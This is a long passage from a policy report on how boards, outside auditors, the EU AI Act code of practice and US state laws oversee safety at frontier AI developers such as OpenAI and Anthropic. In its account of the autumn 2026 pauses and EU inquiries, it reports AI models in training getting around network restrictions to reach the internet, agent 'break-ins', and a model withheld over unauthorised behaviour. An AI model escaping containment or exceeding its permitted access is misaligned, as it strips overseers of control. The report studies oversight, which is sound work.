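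The auditor would then face much more pressure to describe the fault as minor, since one word in the report could cost the client hundreds of millions of dollars. A right to publish would work best if the company also could not cancel the auditor's contract and someone else paid the auditor. Northmoor could grant the right to publish and the non-cancellable contract itself, and propose outside payment at the six companies' next meeting.

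## Board oversight of safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

The White House accord does not specify what powers its board committees should have, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had more elaborate arrangements before they signed. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects directors. If a criterion about boards can achieve anything at an AI company, the effect should be visible at these two.

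### Five things an auditor could check

Under SOC 2's criterion CC1.2, a board should have independence and expertise. To stop a dangerous release, a board also needs information, the authority to act on it, and some protection against being replaced for doing so.

| Element | Evidence an auditor could examine | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Directors' jobs, shares and business ties, and who nominated them | Loyalty to a chief executive that has left no record |
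| Expertise | Directors' careers, contracts with advisers, questions in the minutes | Experts who have no time to read the papers |
| Information | The committee's papers, compared with what staff told executives | Warnings that nobody wrote down |
| Authority to stop a release | The charter or contract, and any occasion when directors used the power | Decisions that the power does not cover, such as the start of a training run |
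| Protection from removal | Who can replace a director, with how many votes and how much notice | Pressure that makes directors give way before anyone removes them |

A board with four of the five can still fail. For example, well-informed experts with the power to stop a release are of little use if the chief executive can replace them the same week. Expertise is also scarce. EqualAI, a nonprofit that advises companies, cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*. In that survey, 66% of directors and executives said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

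### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had unusual formal power. It controlled the company that built the models, and because it was the board of a nonprofit, no shareholder could vote its members out. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode started the company's effort to restructure.

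An auditor who read the charter that October would have found that the board had strong authority and that its directors were very well protected from removal. Neither helped much, because a board has nothing to govern if all the company's staff leave. The auditor might have learned more by asking what the directors knew. Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, later said that the board had found out about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

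### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could object because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

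In October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose a different plan. Under it, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.

#### Authority

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the Group. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Managers therefore cannot avoid its oversight by setting generous thresholds, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001.

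The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) adds that the Foundation and the Group will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. It is unclear whether the committee must approve each release or may only step in to stop one. The difference would matter if managers wanted to launch before the committee could meet. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* suggests that the committee may only step in, since a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions.

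It is also unclear how far the power extends to training. The committee reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the conditions expressly allow it to halt only releases. To stop a training run, the committee would have to argue that the run was an action relating to safety. It would have a good argument for the most dangerous models, since the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during their development whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

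According to OpenAI, the committee has been reviewing releases since 2024, when it studied the safety assessment of the o1 model. There appears to be no public record that it has ever stopped a release. This could be because every release was safe enough or because the committee would approve any release.

#### Information

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. Kolter receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. An auditor could test this easily by comparing Kolter's papers with the directors' papers.

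The condition prevents managers from telling Kolter less than they tell the Group's directors, but it does not help if they tell the directors nothing. For example, a chair with Kolter's rights would not have seen the imaginary developer's memo about biological weapons. The committee has other sources, since OpenAI promised it regular reports on current and future models and regular contact with the safety teams. An auditor would want to know whether and when the committee received the internal warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed.

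#### Independence and expertise

The conditions require a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. Its audit, pay and nominating committees must consist entirely of independent directors. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The rule on the mission is hard to audit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to release a model before a competitor does can argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity will be worse off if a less careful company takes the lead. The minutes would then record a mission-based reason for a decision that a purely commercial board would also have made.

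The overlap between the two boards is a more visible problem. Bret Taylor chairs both. Delaware's conditions required only two of the Foundation's directors, one of them Kolter, to stay off the Group's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. The others can approve a launch plan as directors of the Group and then oversee it as directors of the Foundation. California requires them to take yearly training on their separate duties, and the Group's own compliance officer helps provide that training. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the Group, so a long delay to a profitable model would leave the Foundation with less money to give away.

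Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors arguably tried to do so in 2023, but their failure seems to support Weissman's point. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise letters against the restructuring, was a little more positive. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Hedley called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings".

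The OpenAI Foundation has since strengthened the committee by appointing Paul Christiano to it and to the foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a nonprofit that works on alignment, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. Few boards have a director better able to judge whether a safety argument is sound. A careful auditor would still ask whether he has any remaining financial interest from his time at OpenAI.

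Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board, so the appointment gives the Foundation a director besides Kolter who serves only on its board, which fits Delaware's condition. Under California's memorandum, however, one "current" director of the Foundation must serve only there. Read literally, this means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California may well accept the appointment anyway, but an auditor working from the written criteria would have to raise the discrepancy.

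#### Protection from removal

Neither set of conditions gives Kolter a fixed term. The Foundation must notify California before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but replacing the chair with someone more agreeable would not change that authority. Delaware must receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a new chair.

The attorneys general give directors a protection that the directors of 2023 did not have. California's officials can meet senior managers every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. They get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the Group's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and they can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. A director who thought that managers were hiding something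 could therefore report it to officials with legal powers.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Instead it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees hold Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

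Under the original design, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed and the company reached certain milestones (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 describes a more complicated structure.

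#### The seventh director

The prospectus gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the other shareholders elect three, so a majority depends on the seventh seat. The trust nominates that director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to the person's appointment or removal.

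Suppose that Amodei wants to release a model, the trust's three directors want to wait, and the three directors elected by shareholders side with Amodei. The seventh director then casts the deciding vote. The founders could not have chosen this person, but they could have rejected any nominee who seemed likely to be difficult, and the trust could have refused to nominate anyone too close to the founders. The seventh director is therefore likely to be someone both sides can tolerate. If the trust disagreed with the board's decision, it could replace only its own three directors, who had voted to wait.

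This is still a real constraint on management, but a weaker one than readers would assume from the sentence "the trust elects a majority of the board." An auditor who confirmed only that sentence would leave them with the wrong impression. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly judges in the same article that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

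#### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven founders control most of the other shareholder votes through Founder LLC, a company they own. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that investors who bought ordinary shares hold the remaining 49.9%.

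Anthropic's trust is meant to make the board more independent. Oddly, the trust's control of a majority of seats also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which lets it ignore some of the usual requirements, including the one for an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. This makes the committee less independent, because she is the company's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. At OpenAI Group, the conditions would rule out a member of management for the equivalent seat.

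#### The committee on safety and risk

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, both from outside the company: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing dangerous products and dealing with regulators who may reject them. Neither member has worked as an AI researcher, so the committee probably needs technical advisers more than OpenAI's does. An auditor could check whether it has any, and how much time Narasimhan spends on its papers while running Novartis.

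Public accounts of the prospectus do not describe this committee as having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has. Its charter may grant that power, or the committee may have to persuade the full board, where the seventh director could again be decisive.

Anthropic's directors are better protected from removal than OpenAI's committee chair. Neither the chief executive nor the founders can vote out a director elected by the trust. Once most of the founders have gone, the board will divide into three groups, each elected for three years, so an investor would have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. This rule would also protect directors who are bad at the job.

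The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission. A director who votes to hold back a model can point to that warning if shareholders complain. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, also quoted by Head Topics, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Investors cannot tell from the warning how the directors will vote then.

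### Who decided on the pauses of autumn 2026

Both companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026, which gives some evidence of who makes such decisions in practice.

#### OpenAI

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company's explanation in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* uses "we" and does not name who made the decision. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

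During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

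The Safety and Security Committee can halt this kind of release, yet it does not appear in the public explanations of either decision. It may have been closely involved in private, or it may have had nothing to do because the managers had already stopped the release, and the public record would look the same either way.

An auditor with access to the committee's papers could quickly establish when somebody told Kolter about the incident, any conditions the committee set for restarting, and what evidence its members had seen by 1 October. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. If OpenAI followed its own advice, it should have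 a document that the auditor could request.

No outside auditor appears to have helped end the pause. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November, more than six weeks later. It presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo is allowed to publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

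The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. In addition, the first assessments are about models and safeguards, so they would not necessarily reveal it if the committee had been inactive in September.

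#### Anthropic

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

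The chief executive made the announcement, and the coverage mentions neither the trust nor the safety and risk committee. But the directors had good reason to know about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the prospectus filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Under American securities law, a majority of a company's directors must sign such a filing, and they can be liable if it is materially false. Their signatures are decent evidence that the delay is real and that the board could have asked about it, but not that the board made the decision or would have insisted on it.

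Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, which it put at about twice the rate of a year before. It was not asked whether six weeks were enough. The blog does credit Anthropic for delaying without requiring every rival to do the same, which was a condition of an earlier pledge to slow down.

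Amodei seems to accept part of the criticism. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he warns against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" and calls for independent audits of risk reports.

These decisions were probably good, but they are weak evidence about the boards' oversight. Oversight matters most when managers want to go ahead and directors do not, and in all three cases the managers chose to stop. Stopping also did not obviously cost much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

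### The legal duty to oversee central risks

Directors of Delaware companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, have a legal duty of oversight that no auditor or voluntary scheme can remove. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to them. It also said that a claim that directors breached this duty is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

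Later courts settled on two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and deliberately ignore its warnings. In either case the plaintiff has to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

The Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* made such claims somewhat easier to bring. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not require managers to report to it on food safety and had no regular time to discuss the subject. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. The court let the case continue because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

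EqualAI lists the questions that courts now ask, which would make a decent audit programme. Courts ask whether a committee is responsible for the company's most critical risks, whether managers must keep the board informed, whether they withhold important reports, whether the board has a schedule for discussing these risks, and whether the minutes show that it discussed them. The hypothetical developer whose directors never heard about biological weapons would do badly on nearly all of these questions.

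A board sued for failing to oversee safety might not lose in court. Directors' duty of oversight is mainly about obeying the law, and Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for taking a business risk that turns out badly. Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, was subject to food safety rules, but a developer that trains a dangerous model may have broken no safety rules unless a statute on frontier AI applies to it.

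The standard is also low. Because Pell, the fictional developer, has an accounts committee that reads a two-page safety report twice a year, a plaintiff would struggle to prove that its directors had made no effort at all. The duty therefore gives boards a strong reason to create the documents an auditor needs, but much less reason to read them carefully.

The people with the most to lose from an accident usually cannot bring these claims. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. A public benefit corporation's shareholders can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but in a listed company such as Anthropic they need to own about $2 million of shares. Courts also defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. OpenAI's Foundation is different because the attorneys general can act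 for the public. They have said they may go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, which is probably a more serious threat to its directors than a shareholder's lawsuit.

### When one founder controls the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta can appoint distinguished independent directors, give them a safety committee and let the committee halt releases. If the committee halted a release that Zuckerberg badly wanted, he could use his votes to replace its members, and they would know this when deciding whether to halt it.

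Ordinary shareholders cannot do much about it either. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings. An activist at such a company can win the support of most other investors and still lose the vote. Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which owns xAI, so the same is true at two of the six companies that signed the accord.

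Anthropic argues for founder control in its own case, on the grounds that founders who believe in the mission can ignore investors who want a model released early. That works as long as the founders' judgement is good. If Zuckerberg's judgement were poor, nobody on Meta's board could overrule him for long. By contrast, Anthropic's founders cannot remove the trust's three directors, and OpenAI's chief executive cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors.

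CC1.2 does not distinguish between these companies. An auditor could count Meta's independent directors, find "sufficient members", read the minutes of a conscientious committee and give a clean opinion. To report the difference, the auditor would need a criterion covering who can remove those directors and whether that person also decides which models to release.

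## Voluntary schemes with legal force: the EU code and US state laws

The European Union and several American states attach legal consequences to AI companies' promises about their own governance. In the EU, a developer can sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which applies whether or not the developer signs. In Illinois, a large developer will have to publish a safety framework from 2028, and the state can seek penalties if the developer fails to follow it.

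### What signing the EU code changes

Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code and a statement from the code's drafters, who assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

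The Act states the duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one detailed way to fulfil them. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Signing the code mainly changes how officials check a company's compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time but would still have all its duties under the Act.

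The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would restrict innovation. Nvidia is not on the list either. Meta did sign the White House accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not.

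### Oversight, resources and risk culture

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter is similar to SOC 2's criteria on boards and accountability, but it applies to systemic risks instead of customers' data. It divides responsibility for those risks among four roles.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it in a large company |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
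| Ownership | The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar person, who reports to the overseeing body on whether the company's processes are adequate |

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having met the measure. It can organise itself differently, but then it does not automatically count as having met it. Smaller companies have lighter options, such as making one board member mainly responsible for oversight.

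This is much closer to the three lines model than the accord is, because it separates the people who monitor risk from the people who audit the monitoring. Pell, the fictional developer whose two-person checking team reports to the head of product, would not fit it. Pell's accounts committee might fit, since the drafters give an audit committee as an example and do not specify how much time it must spend on safety.

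The code is less strict about the board itself. It defines "independent" for outside evaluators but not for the body that oversees the company, and it recognises that in some countries the same board both manages and supervises. It does not give the committee an express power to stop a model. Nor does it protect the committee's members from removal, so a founder with most of the votes could replace a committee that satisfied Commitment 8.

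Boards and executives must also oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is an unusual but sensible item for a governance standard, because a safety team that asks for 10,000 hours of chip time and gets 500 cannot test a model properly. An auditor could find both figures in the company's records, but would still have to judge whether 500 hours were enough, because the resources only have to be "appropriate".

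The last part of the commitment is to promote a healthy risk culture. Possible indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff use, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These are easier to test than the "tone at the top". If 40% of a developer's safety researchers said they would be afraid to challenge a launch, an auditor would have a clear reason to investigate. But the indicators are only examples, so a company can choose others.

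#### The decision to go ahead

Signatories also send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed with development, release or use. The company must also identify the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

Like a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but officials read the justification and can require changes. In the earlier example of the chief executive who kept a memo about biological weapons from the board, the developer would have to assess that risk, because every signatory must cover biological weapons. A report that omitted the researchers' doubts about testing would be unlikely to count as a detailed justification.

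Signatories normally submit the full report only by the time the model goes on the EU market, which may be long after they decided to start training it. They must notify the AI Office earlier of the general framework they use, and they must assess risks during development.

### Outside evaluators under the code

A signatory must have independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate its models for systemic risks. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. A small laboratory that earns half its income from one developer would seem not to qualify, although the drafters set no percentage.

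The terms of access are fairly generous. Evaluators should be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards when appropriate, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. A developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then explain the failed search to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may use this second exception quite often because so few qualified evaluators are available.

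Developers send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators along with their own report, subject to confidentiality agreements. The evaluators should keep control over publication, which METR did not fully have at OpenAI. These evaluators assess only the models, and the code calls for outside assurance of the company's risk management only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore have every model tested without ever letting an outsider read the committee's minutes.

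### European enforcement by December 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order measures to reduce risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be $138 million.

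Besides fining a developer, the Commission can ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It had held such discussions for a year before it gained the power to impose fines.

In late August the AI Office sent its first legally binding requests for information. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies received requests about training data and copyright.

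In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

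Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or perhaps January. As of 4 December it had not done so, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The outcome of the cases may depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as an open question. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market.

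If that reading is right, a developer could break its testing commitments for months without legal consequences, provided that nothing escaped. The code's commitments cover development before release, and signatories have agreed to assess risks throughout it. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so where the Act does not apply, those commitments are as voluntary as those in the White House accord.

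### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

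These laws cover catastrophic risks, which Illinois defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages such risks and describes the internal governance practices that ensure it follows the framework. None of the three laws requires independent directors or a board committee.

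The framework has legal force because the developer must comply with it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its framework. The imaginary developer's promise of a board review before every large training run would probably fall outside a SOC 2 report, but in Illinois, training the model without the review would be a violation.

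But the developer doesn't have to make the promise. Illinois requires the framework to cover reviews before a model's release or extensive use inside the company, but not before training. A developer that has made the promise can also drop it, and has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It could therefore remove the board's review and start training weeks before telling the public.

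When a law enforces a company's own promises, each new promise gives the company another way to break the law, so its lawyers will advise it to promise less. DLA Piper (2026) describes all three laws as being about transparency and reporting rather than substantive limits on development.

#### Getting warnings to directors

The Illinois law's most useful provision for boards is about whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. If one of the researchers who wrote the memo about biological weapons had used this channel, the directors would have learned of the danger within about three months.

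The memo alone would not have been enough, since it went to the chief executive as usual. Directors also might not read the quarterly report carefully. But an auditor could compare the log of anonymous reports with the papers the directors received, which is much easier than judging whether the board was well informed.

Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that their own staff use. The summaries are confidential, but they give officials some view of this internal use, which certificates limited to customer products don't cover.

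Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois or New York laws, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of compliance, according to Cooley (2026). Illinois requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Illinois law sets no deadline for finishing the first report, so the public may not see one until well after that start date.

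#### Who can be the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Because the law does not require a licence, a large accounting firm that hires specialists or a laboratory that tests models could qualify. Both would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants usually use that phrase for audits of annual accounts, and it has no agreed meaning yet for audits of an AI developer's safety framework.

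Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer still chooses the auditor, however, and can hire a different one the next year. The law does not limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, and it does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

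#### What the auditor sees and reports

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable, but a ban on copying could make it hard for an auditor to keep the kind of file a peer reviewer would need.

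The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated and "empowered" senior people to carry out its duties. This is the closest the audit comes to SOC 2's criterion on accountability. An auditor who took "empowered" seriously would ask whether the head of safety had ever delayed a release, and what happened afterwards.

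Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as both an audit of compliance and an assessment of controls. The law does not specify which level of assurance the auditor must reach, so two developers could publish similar-looking reports based on very different amounts of audit work.

Readers should at least be able to notice the difference, because the auditor has to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Pell could still hire someone to look at 25 alerts for five days, but it could no longer publish only the conclusion. It would also be hard to present such a brief examination as a detailed assessment of controls.

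Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The developer makes the first decision about whether a finding is a trade secret, though being embarrassing does not make it one. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it offers a model and for five years afterwards, but the attorney general has no automatic right to see it.

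#### What failure costs

A large developer that has no audit, breaks its framework or misses a required publication faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The six-week delay in the earlier Northmoor example was worth $600 million, and the maximum penalties would reach that amount only after about 200 violations.

The developer could lose far more if customers leave after the report is published, unless it redacts the finding. Publication has less effect if the report appears a year after the model's release, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

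A bad report isn't itself a violation, and the law provides no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. DLA Piper considers it uncertain how the audits will affect companies, including those that build products on the audited models. Those companies may read the reports most closely, since AIUC-1 already gives them a reason to collect evidence from their suppliers.

Federal law could replace much of this. A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following federal rules that the state agency has designated as equivalent, but those rules must include independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's. If Congress enacted the accord as it stands, with no rules on auditors' competence or on publication, Illinois would have good reason not to accept it as equivalent.

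### Licensed verifiers and protection from liability

A government could reward companies that accept audits instead of threatening those that refuse. Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, proposes that the government set outcome-based safety standards and license "independent verification organisations" to check them. A developer that joined voluntarily and got a certificate would receive partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises the proposal and argues against it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

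Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' business. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that asked for more than the legal minimum would lose clients to one that did not. Credit rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl adds that customers may not demand strict verification either, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

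The proposal partly addresses this by allowing a verifier to lose its licence if the developers it certified fail to meet the standards. How well this works depends on how quickly someone notices the failures. Suppose a strict verifier earns $4 million a year and a lenient one earns $10 million because it attracts more clients. If the leniency is discovered only after ten years, the lenient verifier has made $100 million, which the strict one would need 25 years to earn. If officials discover it after one year, the lenient verifier makes $10 million and closes, and the strict one overtakes it in the third year.

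A defender of the proposal could therefore accept Scholl's point about incentives and add frequent government checks, such as retesting a random sample of certified models. This would probably work for common failures that a test can reproduce, but it would be much less effective for rare catastrophes. The government would also have to employ the kind of experts that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

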